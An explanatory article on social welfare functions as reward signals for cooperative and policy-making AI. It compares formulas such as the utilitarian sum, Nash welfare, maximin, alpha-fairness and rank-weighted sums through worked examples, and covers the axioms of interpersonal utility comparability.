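# Choosing a social welfare function as the reward for cooperative and policy-making AI

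## Background: one reward for many interests

A social welfare function is a rule that combines individual utilities into one number, which anyone who accepts the rule can use to rank outcomes. A utility is a number for how well one person or agent fares, and in a simulation the designer defines it. Economists devised social welfare functions in the 1930s and 1940s to judge policies that help some people and hurt others. Designers of artificial intelligence use them because AI systems are often trained to maximise one number, and many systems act for several parties whose interests differ, such as a team of robots, the drivers on a road network, or the taxpayers in a simulated economy.

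The designer therefore has to decide how to combine the separate interests. The most familiar way is to add up the utilities, but the designer can also multiply them, count only the worst-off party's utility, or subtract a penalty for inequality from the total. The same learning method can produce quite different behaviour under each option, and nothing in the method favours one of them.

### Reinforcement learning in a few terms

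Reinforcement learning is training by trial. An agent, here a program that acts, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that the designer has attached to what just happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game or a simulated year, and the return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects over it. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

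G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1, 0 and 10, the return is 1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that tend to lead to high returns more likely.

The method needs only samples of the world, not equations for it. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that this makes it useful where a simulator is easier to build than an exact model. But the algorithms are sensitive to their settings and starting conditions, and they can settle on a poor policy with no outward sign. So in any experiment with welfare functions, when agents do badly under some formula, the cause may be the formula or a failure in training.

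Rawat also notes that economists who estimate models of behaviour put much of their effort into finding out what the objective is, whereas engineers typically take the objective as given and ask how to compute a good policy for it. Taking the objective as given is reasonable for a robot arm that has to pick up a cup, but for a system that serves several parties, the choice of objective is itself in dispute.

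### From one return to several

With a single agent, any two policies can be compared, and the one with the higher expected return is better. "Best" therefore has a definite meaning, even if the best policy is very hard to find or the designer chose a foolish reward.

Add a second agent with its own reward, and each joint policy, meaning one policy per agent, produces a pair of returns. Here are three joint policies with invented numbers:

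| Joint policy | Agent 1's return | Agent 2's return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 4 |

C can be ruled out because both agents do better under B. Economists call this the Pareto principle, which says that a change is an improvement if it is an improvement for everyone. The principle cannot rank A against B, because agent 1 does better under A and agent 2 under B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, public policy usually has this problem, since most changes hurt some groups for the benefit of others. More training does not solve it, because even a designer who knew all six numbers exactly would need a rule for combining the returns to identify a best policy. The choice of rule affects the result, since A has the higher total, 12 to 11, but B has the higher minimum return, 5 to 2.

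Game theorists often don't rank the outcomes and instead look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Equilibria are useful for predicting where self-interested learners might end up, but they are a poor guide to which outcome a designer should want. In a sequential social dilemma, for example, which is a multi-step game, each agent gains by playing selfishly, but all the agents would be better off if they cooperated.

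*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) orders multi-agent models by their rewards, from a single agent, to several agents with a shared payoff, to several agents with arbitrary payoffs. Combining the agents' returns with a social welfare function turns a problem with arbitrary payoffs into one with a shared payoff. If one controller then picks every agent's action, the problem becomes a single-agent one in which each choice is a combination of actions.

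Garrido-Merchán stresses that the reduction does not hold for agents that learn separately. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and the shared payoff is the same either way. Each robot has to pick a side by itself, however, so they may still collide. The combined reward determines which outcomes count as good but does not solve the agents' coordination problem.

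### Shared objectives, planners and social preferences

The most direct way to use a social welfare function is to apply it to the agents' utilities and give every agent the result as its reward. If that reward is the sum of their returns, for example, an agent gains nothing by taking a unit from its partner. Because the agents share one reward, their interests don't conflict, although they may still fail to coordinate.

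A planner is a learning system that sets rules for other agents, such as tax rates. Here only the planner receives the combined number. The agents it governs still pursue their own utility and adjust their behaviour to the rules accordingly. Suppose two workers earn 10 and 2, and treat income as utility for simplicity. The planner introduces a 50% income tax and splits the revenue equally. If neither worker changed behaviour, they would end up with 8 and 4. But the higher earner now keeps less of each extra unit earned and cuts output to 6, leaving them with 5 and 3.

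For a planner whose reward is total income, the tax is a mistake: it has lowered the total from 12 to 8. For a planner whose reward is the lowest income it is a success, since the poorer worker has gone from 2 to 3. Either planner can discover the size of the cut in output by trying the tax. The AI Economist, a simulated economy in which a learning system sets the income tax, works this way. (Economists also use the phrase "social planner" for an imaginary figure who allocates goods and labour to everyone directly. A learned planner of the kind described here has less power, because it can change only the terms on which others choose.)

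There is another way to make agents take account of one another, and it involves no combined number at all. Each agent keeps its own reward, and the designer adds a term for how the others fare. With two agents and a weight w on the other's reward, agent 1's new reward is

r₁′ = r₁ + w·r₂

and agent 2's is the mirror image. In their review of earlier work, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, count such social preferences among the devices that can stabilise cooperation between learning agents.

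Agents with social preferences can still disagree about what is best. If w is one half in the example above, agent 1 scores joint policy A at 11 and B at 8.5, while agent 2 scores A at 7 and B at 8. They agree only when w exceeds 0.75, because agent 2 then also scores A above B. At w = 1, both agents maximise the plain total, so they share an objective. When w is below 1, each agent has its own ranking, the weights may differ between agents, and a researcher still needs a measure of how well the group did as a whole.

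### Where the social welfare function comes from

*A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1938) introduced the social welfare function. Abram Bergson published it under his original surname, Burk. Paul Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) did much to make the idea famous. Many years later, Samuelson wrote in *Abram Bergson*, a memoir of his friend, that much of his own work on welfare economics owed virtually everything to the 1938 article.

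The two men were looking for a middle way between two schools. Older economists such as Marshall and Pigou had compared utilities across people and added them. Their successors, among them Hicks and Kaldor, gave up such comparisons and had little left except the Pareto principle. In 1939 Kaldor and Hicks tried to extend that principle with compensation tests. On Kaldor's version, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections. First, such a test can rank each of two situations above the other. Second, if the winners do compensate the losers, the change already satisfies the Pareto principle, and if they don't, the possibility of compensation does nothing for the losers.

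Bergson and Samuelson kept the older school's aim of a complete ranking. They wrote social welfare as

W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x))

where x is a state of society and Uᵢ(x) is individual i's utility in that state. Once somebody has specified W, every pair of states has a ranking, including pairs in which some people gain and others lose. Samuelson considered the many efficient positions that run from one person having all the advantage to another having it all. Without a well-defined W, he wrote, it is "impossible to decide which of these points is best". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, quote the passage in their reconstruction of the debate.

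Samuelson's position on the form of W was that "any possible opinion is admissible". Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that the function was therefore useless for making policy decisions, because its mathematical form was unspecified beyond its commitment to the Pareto principle. A theorist can leave the form open, but training code has to compute the reward, so anyone who trains a system on a social welfare function has to choose a specific formula.

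Kenneth Arrow used the name "social welfare function" for something else, a procedure that turns any set of individual rankings into one ranking for the society. His 1951 impossibility theorem shows that no such procedure can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. Samuelson complained in the memoir that non-specialists had mistaken this for a proof that Bergson's function could not exist. Fleurbaey and Mongin criticize some of Samuelson's arguments but agree that the theorem does not rule out Bergson's function. The functions used in AI training are closer to Bergson's, since the designer applies a single formula to utility numbers that are already given.

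### Why the choice of formula is a value judgement

One can test how much a tax reduces output, but whether the loss is worth accepting to raise the lowest income is an ethical question. Any particular social welfare function W implies an answer to it. Samuelson credits Bergson with clarifying this distinction between testable and ethical questions. Kumar and colleagues restate it for AI researchers, and their experiment illustrates it well.

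They placed six language-model agents on a small grid, where the agents gathered resources for two projects while an overseer removed the lowest contributor every ten turns. The researchers then searched for the set of written rules, or constitution, that maximised a single score: 0.5 times productivity, plus 0.3 times the share of agents that survive, minus 0.2 times the rate of conflict. They present productivity as the utilitarian part and survival as the part that protects the worst-off. (The score combines measures of the whole group instead of individual utilities, so it is a social welfare function only in a loose sense.)

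| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found by the search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |
| Written by a language model in one attempt | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| "Be helpful, harmless, honest" | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |

The rules that the search found rank first under any positive weights because they score at least as well as the others on every measure. The order of the other two depends on the weights. A designer who weighted conflict more than about 2.3 times as heavily as productivity would rank the helpful, harmless and honest rules above the language model's. The survival term, which is the formula's term for the worst-off, did not affect the order of these three. The overseer removes four of the six agents even when all goes well, so each set of rules earned the same 0.1 for survival.

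Adding up money values involves a value judgement too, though it looks neutral. Cost-benefit analysts often add up what each person would pay for a policy, which gives more weight to rich people's preferences because they can pay more. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) discusses two economists, Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael, who defend the method but acknowledge that it would recommend moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one.

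Manski is also uneasy about who chooses the function. Samuelson held society responsible for supplying W and thought economists could properly work out the consequences of values they did not share. Manski argues that in practice society's stated aims are too vague to yield a function, so economists hypothesise one, based partly on what people seem to value and partly on what keeps the analysis tractable. He warns that some may deliberately pick a function that justifies a policy they already favour. A programmer who writes the reward for an AI system is in much the same position and has the same temptations.

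That leaves three questions for anyone who wants to train a system on a social welfare function. What does each formula reward, including in the cases where it gives bad results? What do cooperating agents and planners learn under it? And who should choose the formula, by what procedure and by what right?

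## What each formula rewards

The table below gives invented utilities for three agents under four policies, with four summary figures for each policy.

| Policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total | Product | Lowest | Gini index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 9 | 20 | 30 | 180 | 1 | 0.42 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 384 | 4 | 0.22 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 150 | 5 | 0.04 |
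| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 | 0 |

The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when all agents have the same amount and rises as the gaps between them widen. A has the highest total, B the highest product, C the highest minimum and D the lowest Gini index. D is an odd choice, though, because all three agents are better off under either B or C.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe some properties that a fair formula should have:

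- Monotonicity: if one agent gains and nobody loses, the score rises.
- Symmetry: if the agents swap utilities, the score stays the same.
- The Pigou-Dalton principle: if utility passes from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, the score rises, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

The first two properties settle some comparisons on their own. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) describes two agents who can end up with either (15, 10) or (1, 11). Agent 2 prefers the second outcome, but no formula with both properties can rank it first, because the first outcome gives more to the better-off agent (15 rather than 11) and to the worse-off agent (10 rather than 1). Monotonicity also rules out D. The three properties together can't decide among A, B and C, because each of those policies comes first under some formula that has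 all three.

### The utilitarian sum

The utilitarian sum adds up the utilities of all the agents:

W = Σ uᵢ

The formula's main attraction is that a unit of utility counts the same whoever receives it. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts a formal argument for it, in which the economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum from two requirements: individuals and society should both choose rationally between risky prospects, and society should be indifferent whenever every individual is. A simpler argument is that someone about to land at random in one of the three agents' positions can expect a utility of 10 under A, 8 under B and 5.3 under C, so A looks like the best bet.

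The standard objection to the sum is that it does not depend on distribution. It gives (10, 10, 10) the same score as A's (1, 9, 20). Fan and colleagues point out that it also ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4).

A utilitarian can reply that an extra unit of money is worth less to people who already have a lot. Suppose the figures in the table were incomes and utility were the logarithm of income. Ranking by the sum of logarithms is the same as ranking by the product of incomes, so B would have the highest total utility. This is a good reply to worries about unequal incomes, but it doesn't answer the objection about unequal utilities, because the sum still doesn't depend on how utility is distributed.

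Another response is to keep the sum but give more weight to whoever is losing out. Fan and colleagues imagine a delivery company whose learning system serves some locations badly. The engineers raise the reward for deliveries to those locations, and the system starts to neglect others. The table shows part of the reason. A weight of 4 on agent 1 puts B ahead of A, 36 to 33, but the weight stays on agent 1 however well off that agent is. If agents 1 and 3 swapped places, so that agent 1 got 20 under A and 12 under B, the same weight would increase A's lead from 6 points to 30.

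### Nash welfare

Nash welfare multiplies the utilities:

W = u₁ × u₂ × … × u_N

Many researchers instead use the geometric mean, the Nth root of this product for N agents, which ranks policies in the same order. The product formula comes from John Nash's 1950 analysis of bargaining between two people.

Nash welfare multiplies the agents' utilities together, so it rewards proportional gains. Moving from A to B multiplies agent 1's utility by 4, agent 2's by 0.89 and agent 3's by 0.6, which multiplies the product by 2.13. Moving from B to C multiplies the utilities by 1.25, 0.625 and 0.5, which multiplies the product by 0.39, so B has the highest product of the three. A 10% gain counts the same for every agent, so an extra unit of utility counts for more when it goes to an agent with low utility. Fan and colleagues choose Nash welfare as their main example of a fair formula partly because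 it falls between the sum and maximin.

The usual difficulty with Nash welfare is that proportions need a zero point. If one agent's utility is 0, the product is 0 however well the others do, and two negative utilities multiply to a positive number. Designers therefore measure utilities from a stated zero point. Stastny and colleagues use the disagreement value, which is what an agent gets if bargaining fails, and Hall and colleagues suggest a worst-case benchmark such as minimal service. The choice of zero point can change the result. Setting it at −5 adds 5 to every utility in the table, and A then overtakes B, by 2,100 to 1,989.

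### Maximin

Under maximin, the score is the utility of the worst-off agent:

W = min(u₁, …, u_N)

C therefore ranks first. Someone assigned at random to one of the three positions, who cared only about avoiding the worst result, would choose C. The philosopher John Rawls made the best-known case for giving priority to the worst-off, although he applied it to a society's basic institutions and measured advantage by goods such as income and wealth.

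Maximin can impose large losses on other agents for a small gain to the worst-off. Compared with B, policy C gives agent 1 one more unit, while the other two agents lose nine units between them. Maximin would still rank C first if agent 1 gained only a hundredth of a unit, or if a million agents each lost as much as agent 3 does. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, object that maximin often leads to solutions that are inefficient overall.

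Maximin also gives the same score to all outcomes with the same minimum. D scores 3, and so would (3, 50, 50). Fan and colleagues mention breaking ties by comparing the second-lowest utility, then the third, and so on. Stastny and colleagues instead consider only Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which no agent could gain without another losing. Both repairs deal with the ties, but C still ranks above B.

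### Alpha-fairness

Alpha-fairness is a family of formulas with one adjustable number, α, which sets how much priority worse-off agents get:

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1

There is an equivalent version that is easier to read, the power mean, with p = 1 − α:

M = ((1/N) Σ uᵢ^p)^(1/p), or the geometric mean when p = 0

The two versions always rank policies in the same order. In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) favour the power mean because a policy that gives every agent utility c scores c. At α = 0 the power mean is the average, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum. At α = 1 it is Nash welfare, and as α grows without limit it approaches maximin. The four policies score as follows.

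| α | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (utilitarian sum) | 10 | 8 | 5.33 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 7.64 | 5.32 | 3 |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 5.65 | 7.27 | 5.31 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.58 | 6.55 | 5.29 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 4.52 | 5.18 | 3 |
| No limit (maximin) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

B's score of 7.27 at α = 1 means that, under Nash welfare, B is equal in value to giving each agent 7.27. Those equal shares would total 21.8 rather than 24, so a designer who accepts α = 1 would give up as much as 2.2 units of the total to make B's shares equal.

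A ranks first when α is below about 0.59, B when α is between about 0.59 and 4.7, and C when α is higher. For positive utilities, every formula in the family with a finite α above 0 satisfies monotonicity, symmetry and the Pigou-Dalton principle, so those properties can't determine the choice between A, B and C.

A designer can make the choice of α more concrete by asking how much more a gain should count when it goes to someone poorer. If one agent has half the utility of another, a small gain to the poorer one counts 2^α times as much. That means it counts equally at α = 0, twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2. To prefer C to B, a designer would have to count the poorer agent's gain about 26 times as much. Some people will find that excessive, which gives them a reason to reject C that doesn't depend on this example. But the mathematics doesn't determine what the ratio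 should be. The family also has the same zero-point problem, since it requires positive utilities when α is 1 or more.

In *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026), Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh trace the power-mean family to work by Anthony Atkinson in 1970 and compare it with one from Serge-Christophe Kolm:

W = (1/q) log Σ wᵢ exp(q uᵢ), with q below 0 and weights wᵢ that sum to 1

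Power means are sensitive to the ratios between people's utilities, while Kolm's formula is sensitive to the absolute gaps. This is because a power mean doubles when everyone's utility doubles, and Kolm's formula rises by one unit when everyone gains one unit. The gap between 101 and 102 is therefore trivial under a power mean, but under Kolm's formula it matters as much as the gap between 1 and 2.

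### Rank-weighted sums

A rank-weighted sum gives each agent a weight according to its position. Sort the agents from worst-off to best-off, call the lowest utility x₁, the next x₂ and so on, and compute

W = Σ wₖxₖ, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w_N ≥ 0

Many authors call these functions generalised Gini welfare, and the usual reference is Weymark's *Generalized gini inequality indices* (1981). The formula avoids the delivery company's problem because the weights go with positions, so if the agents swap places, the extra weight moves to whoever is now worst-off. Equal weights give the utilitarian sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest position gives maximin.

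| Weights, worst-off first | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 (utilitarian sum) | 30 | 24 | 16 | 9 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 41 | 40 | 31 | 18 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 11 | 16 | 15 | 9 |
| 1, 0, 0 (maximin) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Siddique and colleagues show that a rank-weighted sum satisfies their tests of efficiency, equity and impartiality if the weights are all positive and strictly decreasing. These tests closely match the three properties above. Only the 3, 2, 1 row in the table meets the condition on weights. *Exploring A New Class of Inequality Measures and Associated Value Judgements* starts from a function of this type, which Creedy and Subramanian call Borda-type after the voting method that awards points by place. This function generates the ordinary Gini index.

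The row 1, 1, 0 gives equal weight to the worst-off two-thirds of the agents and no weight to the rest. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) studies objectives of this kind, where α is a share of the population and is unrelated to alpha-fairness. These objectives satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle only for transfers from someone outside the worst-off share to someone inside it. If agent 2 gave a unit to agent 1 in policy B, the score would remain 12 because both agents are in that share.

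One argument for rank weights is relative deprivation, the idea that how badly off people are depends partly on how many others are ahead of them. *The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index* (2020) interprets the weights this way. Rank-weighted sums also have a practical advantage over Nash welfare because they work with zero and negative utilities.

The weakness of rank-weighted formulas is that their weights depend only on the order of the agents' outcomes. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 from worst-off to best-off, moving a unit from the middle agent to the worst-off one adds one point to the score, whether the gap between them is 2 or 2,000. Under alpha-fairness, the same transfer raises the score more when the gap is wide.

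### Penalties for inequality and levelling down

An equality-penalised objective takes total output and reduces it by some measure of inequality, often because the total leaves out the harm that inequality does. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) mentions lost economic opportunity and damage to health. A simulation in which agents only earn and spend coins contains neither harm, so the penalty has to stand in for them.

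The penalty can be a subtraction. Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents with

W = V₁ + V₂ − β × E|e₁ − e₂|

where V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected returns, e₁ and e₂ are running totals of their rewards in which older rewards fade, E is an average over possible histories, and β sets the size of the penalty. The alternative is to multiply total output by an equality score between 0 and 1, as Zheng and colleagues do.

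The well-known danger is levelling down, which means raising measured equality by making some agents worse off and nobody better off. A designer who only minimised the Gini index would choose D, with 3 for everyone, even though C offers 5, 5 and 6. Hall and colleagues make the same point with costs, where lower is better. If one outcome costs two agents 1 and 2, and another costs them 3 each, both agents prefer the first. But the first has a Gini index of 1/6, while the second has 0. Three other common inequality measures (the Jain index, the coefficient of variation and the Hoover index) also rate the second outcome as more equal. Hall and colleagues conclude that such measures may be useful for evaluating a system, but that optimising them can produce outcomes that are worse for everyone.

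Including total output in the objective reduces the danger, but whether it removes it depends on the size of the penalty.

### Equality times productivity as a rank-weighted sum

Zheng and colleagues define their objective for N agents with incomes xᵢ as follows:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N Σ xᵢ)

equality = 1 − (N/(N − 1)) × Gini

productivity = Σ xᵢ

objective = equality × productivity

The factor N/(N − 1) corrects for small groups. When one agent has everything, the Gini index is (N − 1)/N, so the factor makes equality exactly 0.

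The product sounds like an even balance between two goals. A calculation from the published definitions shows something more specific. Write S for total income and G for the sum of the gaps between agents, counting each pair once. The double sum in the Gini index counts each pair twice, so the index equals G/(NS). Substituting this gives

equality × productivity = S × (1 − (N/(N − 1)) × G/(NS)) = S − G/(N − 1)

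The product is therefore total income minus a penalty on the gaps between incomes. If we now treat policy A's figures as incomes, the gaps are 8, 11 and 19, which add up to 38, so the score is 30 − 38/2 = 11.

The next step is to find each agent's weight. The k-th poorest agent has k − 1 agents below it and N − k above. An extra unit of income widens its gaps with those below and narrows its gaps with those above, so G changes by (k − 1) − (N − k) = 2k − N − 1. The weight on that agent's income is

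1 − (2k − N − 1)/(N − 1) = 2(N − k)/(N − 1)

The weights always fall in even steps from 2 for the poorest agent to 0 for the richest. For three agents they are 2, 1 and 0, as in one row of the earlier table. The scores are then 11, 16, 15 and 9, so B comes first.

The richest agent's income has no effect on the score. In policy B, the score would be 16 whether agent 3 had 8, 12 or 1,200. With two agents the weights are 2 and 0, so the objective is twice the lower income. A designer who used it here as a compromise between equality and output would in fact be using maximin.

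The richest agent's income still matters to a planner, because tax can move it to others. If a planner took 3 units from agent 3 in policy B and shared them equally among all three agents, the incomes would be 5, 9 and 10, and the score would rise from 16 to 19. If the 3 units disappeared instead, the score would stay at 16.

The zero weight comes from the small-group correction. Economists often credit the uncorrected measure, mean income times one minus the Gini index, to Amartya Sen's *Real National Income* (1976). *Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings* (2023) explains that this measure belongs to the rank-weighted family. Using total rather than mean income, the uncorrected weights for three agents are 5/3, 1 and 1/3, from poorest to richest, and in general the richest of N agents has a weight of 1/N. The scores for A to D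 become 17.3, 18.7, 15.3 and 9, so B still wins, but A now beats C. The correction makes almost no difference with thousands of agents, but it does matter in Zheng and colleagues' main simulations, which used four and ten agents.

The objective, equality times productivity, also measures coins rather than utility. The simulated agents' utility falls as they work more, but the objective does not directly account for their effort.

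Zheng and colleagues also used a second objective they call utilitarian, a weighted sum of utilities in which each weight is proportional to one over the agent's income and the weights add up to 1. This differs a good deal from the plain sum. If utility were just income, the formula would reduce to N/Σ(1/xᵢ), the harmonic mean, which is alpha-fairness at α = 2. By that measure, A scores 2.58 and B scores 6.55. In the simulation, utility also depends on labour and on diminishing returns to money, so the match is not exact, but the inverse-income weights still give strong priority to the poor.

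### When a penalty rewards harm

The same method gives a general warning, again as a calculation. Suppose a designer subtracts λ times the sum of the gaps:

W = S − λG

The k-th poorest agent has a weight of 1 − λ(2k − N − 1), and the richest has 1 − λ(N − 1). Once λ exceeds 1/(N − 1), the richest agent's weight is negative, and the system earns reward by harming that agent even if nobody else gains. Equality times productivity is the case where λ equals 1/(N − 1), so the richest agent's weight is zero.

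For three agents, the threshold is 0.5. With λ = 1, policy B scores 24 − 16 = 8. Cutting agent 3 from 12 to 8 raises the score to 12, even though it helps nobody. Policy D also beats B, with a score of 9, although all three agents are worse off under D. If λ is greater than 1, reducing everybody to the poorest agent's level raises the score of any unequal outcome, whatever the number of agents.

The threshold falls as the group grows, from 1 for two agents to about 0.11 for ten and about 0.01 for a hundred. A designer who tunes λ in a small simulation and then adds agents can cross the threshold without changing the formula. Dividing G by the number of agents avoids this, since any λ up to 1 is then safe. The threshold is only a rough guide to the penalty that Stastny and colleagues used, because theirs applies to totals of reward that fade over time and not to final returns. When Hall and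 colleagues add an inequality term to an average cost, they address the problem directly by requiring the combined cost to rise whenever any agent's cost rises.

Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself might accept some levelling down for the sake of equality. A designer who added the penalty to help the poor can't defend levelling down that way, because it doesn't help them.

### The formulas compared

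The table assumes positive utilities, measured from the stated zero point where the formula needs one.

| Formula | Does it respect improvements for all? | Does it favour transfers to the poorer? | Does it respond to every agent's gain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian sum | Yes | No, it is neutral | Yes |
| Nash welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | Only if the minimum rises | No, only to the worst-off agent's |
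| Alpha-fairness, finite α above 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-weighted sum, positive and strictly decreasing weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equality times productivity | Yes | Yes | No, the richest agent's gain adds nothing |
| Total minus λ × gaps, λ between 0 and 1/(N − 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total minus λ × gaps, λ above 1/(N − 1) | No | Yes | No, the richest agent's gain lowers the score |
| Minimising the Gini index alone | No | Yes | No, the richest agent's gain lowers the score |

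## What the utility numbers must mean

Every formula above takes the utilities as given, but utility numbers, like temperatures, depend on a choice of unit and zero point. With one agent, the choice doesn't matter, because doubling all its utilities or adding 10 to them doesn't change which outcome is best. With several agents, the choice can change which outcome a formula ranks first.

Suppose outcome P gives two agents utilities of 10 and 4, and outcome Q gives them 6 and 7.

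| Change to the numbers | P | Q | Higher sum | Higher product | Higher minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10, 4 | 6, 7 | P | Q | Q |
| Double agent 2's utilities | 10, 8 | 6, 14 | Q | Q | P |
| Add 10 to agent 2's utilities | 10, 14 | 6, 17 | P | P | P |
| Add 10 to both agents' utilities | 20, 14 | 16, 17 | P | P | Q |
| Take base-10 logarithms of all utilities | 1, 0.60 | 0.78, 0.85 | Q | Q | Q |

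Each agent's situation is the same in every row, but doubling agent 2's units reverses the result for the sum and the minimum, though not for the product. Adding 10 to agent 2's original utilities reverses it for the product and the minimum, but not for the sum.

Whether this matters depends on interpersonal comparability, meaning which comparisons between different agents' utility numbers are meaningful. If a unit means the same for both agents, doubling agent 2's utilities is a mistake. If agent 2's units are arbitrary, the second row is as valid as the first, and adding up the utilities lets an arbitrary choice of units determine the outcome. The remedy is to use only formulas that give the same ranking after any change that preserves the meaningful comparisons, which rules out some formulas before fairness is considered.

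The idea comes from attempts to get around Arrow's impossibility theorem, which applies when we know only how each person ranks the options. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) and later work that more rules become available once some comparisons between people are possible. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) and Kevin Roberts (1980) worked out which rules fit which comparisons. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that this richer information offers the most promising way around Arrow's result. Hall and colleagues adapt these results for engineers who design automated systems, as do Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*.

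### The axioms behind the results

Hall and colleagues start with a rule that produces a ranking of outcomes for every possible set of individual utilities. They ask it to satisfy the Pareto principle and two further axioms:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the agents' utilities in those two outcomes.
- Continuity: a tiny error in the utilities cannot overturn a clear ranking.

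If there are at least three outcomes, these axioms imply that one continuous function of the utilities can represent the whole ranking. In *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, Hammond (1996) credits the underlying result, known as welfarism, to d'Aspremont and Gevers and to Sen. Under welfarism, facts such as who did the work or who was promised what matter only if they affect the utilities. An optional fourth axiom, anonymity (also called symmetry), suits agents of equal standing but not, say, water users with different legal rights.

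Independence rules out fixing arbitrary units by dividing each agent's utilities by their range over the available outcomes. If P and Q are the only outcomes, this method always produces a tie, because agent 1's loss from moving from P to Q and agent 2's gain both become exactly 1. Now add an outcome of (0, 5), which is worse than Q for both agents. Agent 1's range grows from 4 to 10 and agent 2's stays at 3, so agent 1's loss shrinks to 0.4 and Q ranks higher. If the extra outcome is instead (7, 0), which is worse than P for both, P ranks higher. The choice between P and Q therefore depends on an outcome that nobody would pick. Hall and colleagues give a similar example and warn that this dependence opens the ranking to manipulation.

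### Four kinds of comparability

Hall and colleagues distinguish four classes, which they state in terms of costs. The table restates them in utilities.

| What is comparable across agents | A meaningful statement | Axioms besides the basic three | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels only | Agent 1 is worse off than agent 2 | Anonymity and equity | Maximin |
| Nothing (separate scales) | Agent 1 gains twice as much from P as from Q | A benchmark outcome, which loosens independence | Nash welfare |
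| Differences only | Agent 1 loses more than agent 2 gains | None | Weighted utilitarian sum |
| Levels and differences | Both of the comparisons between agents above | None | Mean utility plus an inequality term |

**Levels only.** Any increasing function, such as the logarithm, can be applied to everyone's utilities without losing information, as long as it is the same function for all. The basic axioms and anonymity then leave only rules that depend on one position in the order, such as the worst-off agent, the median or the best-off. With two agents, these rules are the minimum and the maximum, and P would win under the maximum. Hall and colleagues reach maximin by adding an equity axiom much like the Pigou-Dalton principle, which says that a transfer to a worse-off agent never makes things worse if it keeps the two agents in the same order. Rules based on the median or the best-off agent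 violate this axiom, because the score drops when that agent gives something to a poorer one. Maximin therefore requires an ethical premise in addition to the limit on information.

**Separate scales.** Each agent's utilities have their own unit and zero. This assumption is reasonable for drivers who value their time differently, or for electricity producers whose costs nobody can verify. Under the three basic axioms, the only possible rules are dictatorial, meaning the ranking always follows one particular agent's utility. If anonymity is also required, no rule is possible.

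Hall and colleagues avoid this problem by loosening independence so that the ranking may also depend on one fixed benchmark outcome that is worse for everyone than any of the options. The formula is then the product of the agents' gains over the benchmark, each raised to a power, and anonymity makes the powers equal. This also explains why the product failed when agent 2's utilities rose by 10. If the benchmark is an actual outcome, such as no service, its utility for agent 2 also rises by 10, so the gains don't change. Q's gains are still 6 and 7, the other option's are still 10 and 4, and Q still has the higher product.

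Shilov and colleagues apply this to irrigation. Suppose farmer i gains an unknown amount qᵢ from each unit of water, and the benchmark is no water. The qᵢ multiply the score of every allocation by the same factor, so they don't affect which allocation scores highest. If two farmers' powers reflect water rights in a ratio of 3 to 1, the best split of 100 units is 75 and 25, whatever the farmers grow. Many places already divide water in proportion to rights.

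If only differences in utility can be compared between agents, all agents share a unit but each has its own zero. The three basic axioms then lead to a weighted sum, and anonymity makes the weights equal. Adding 10 to agent 2's utilities adds 10 to the score of every outcome, so the ranking doesn't change.

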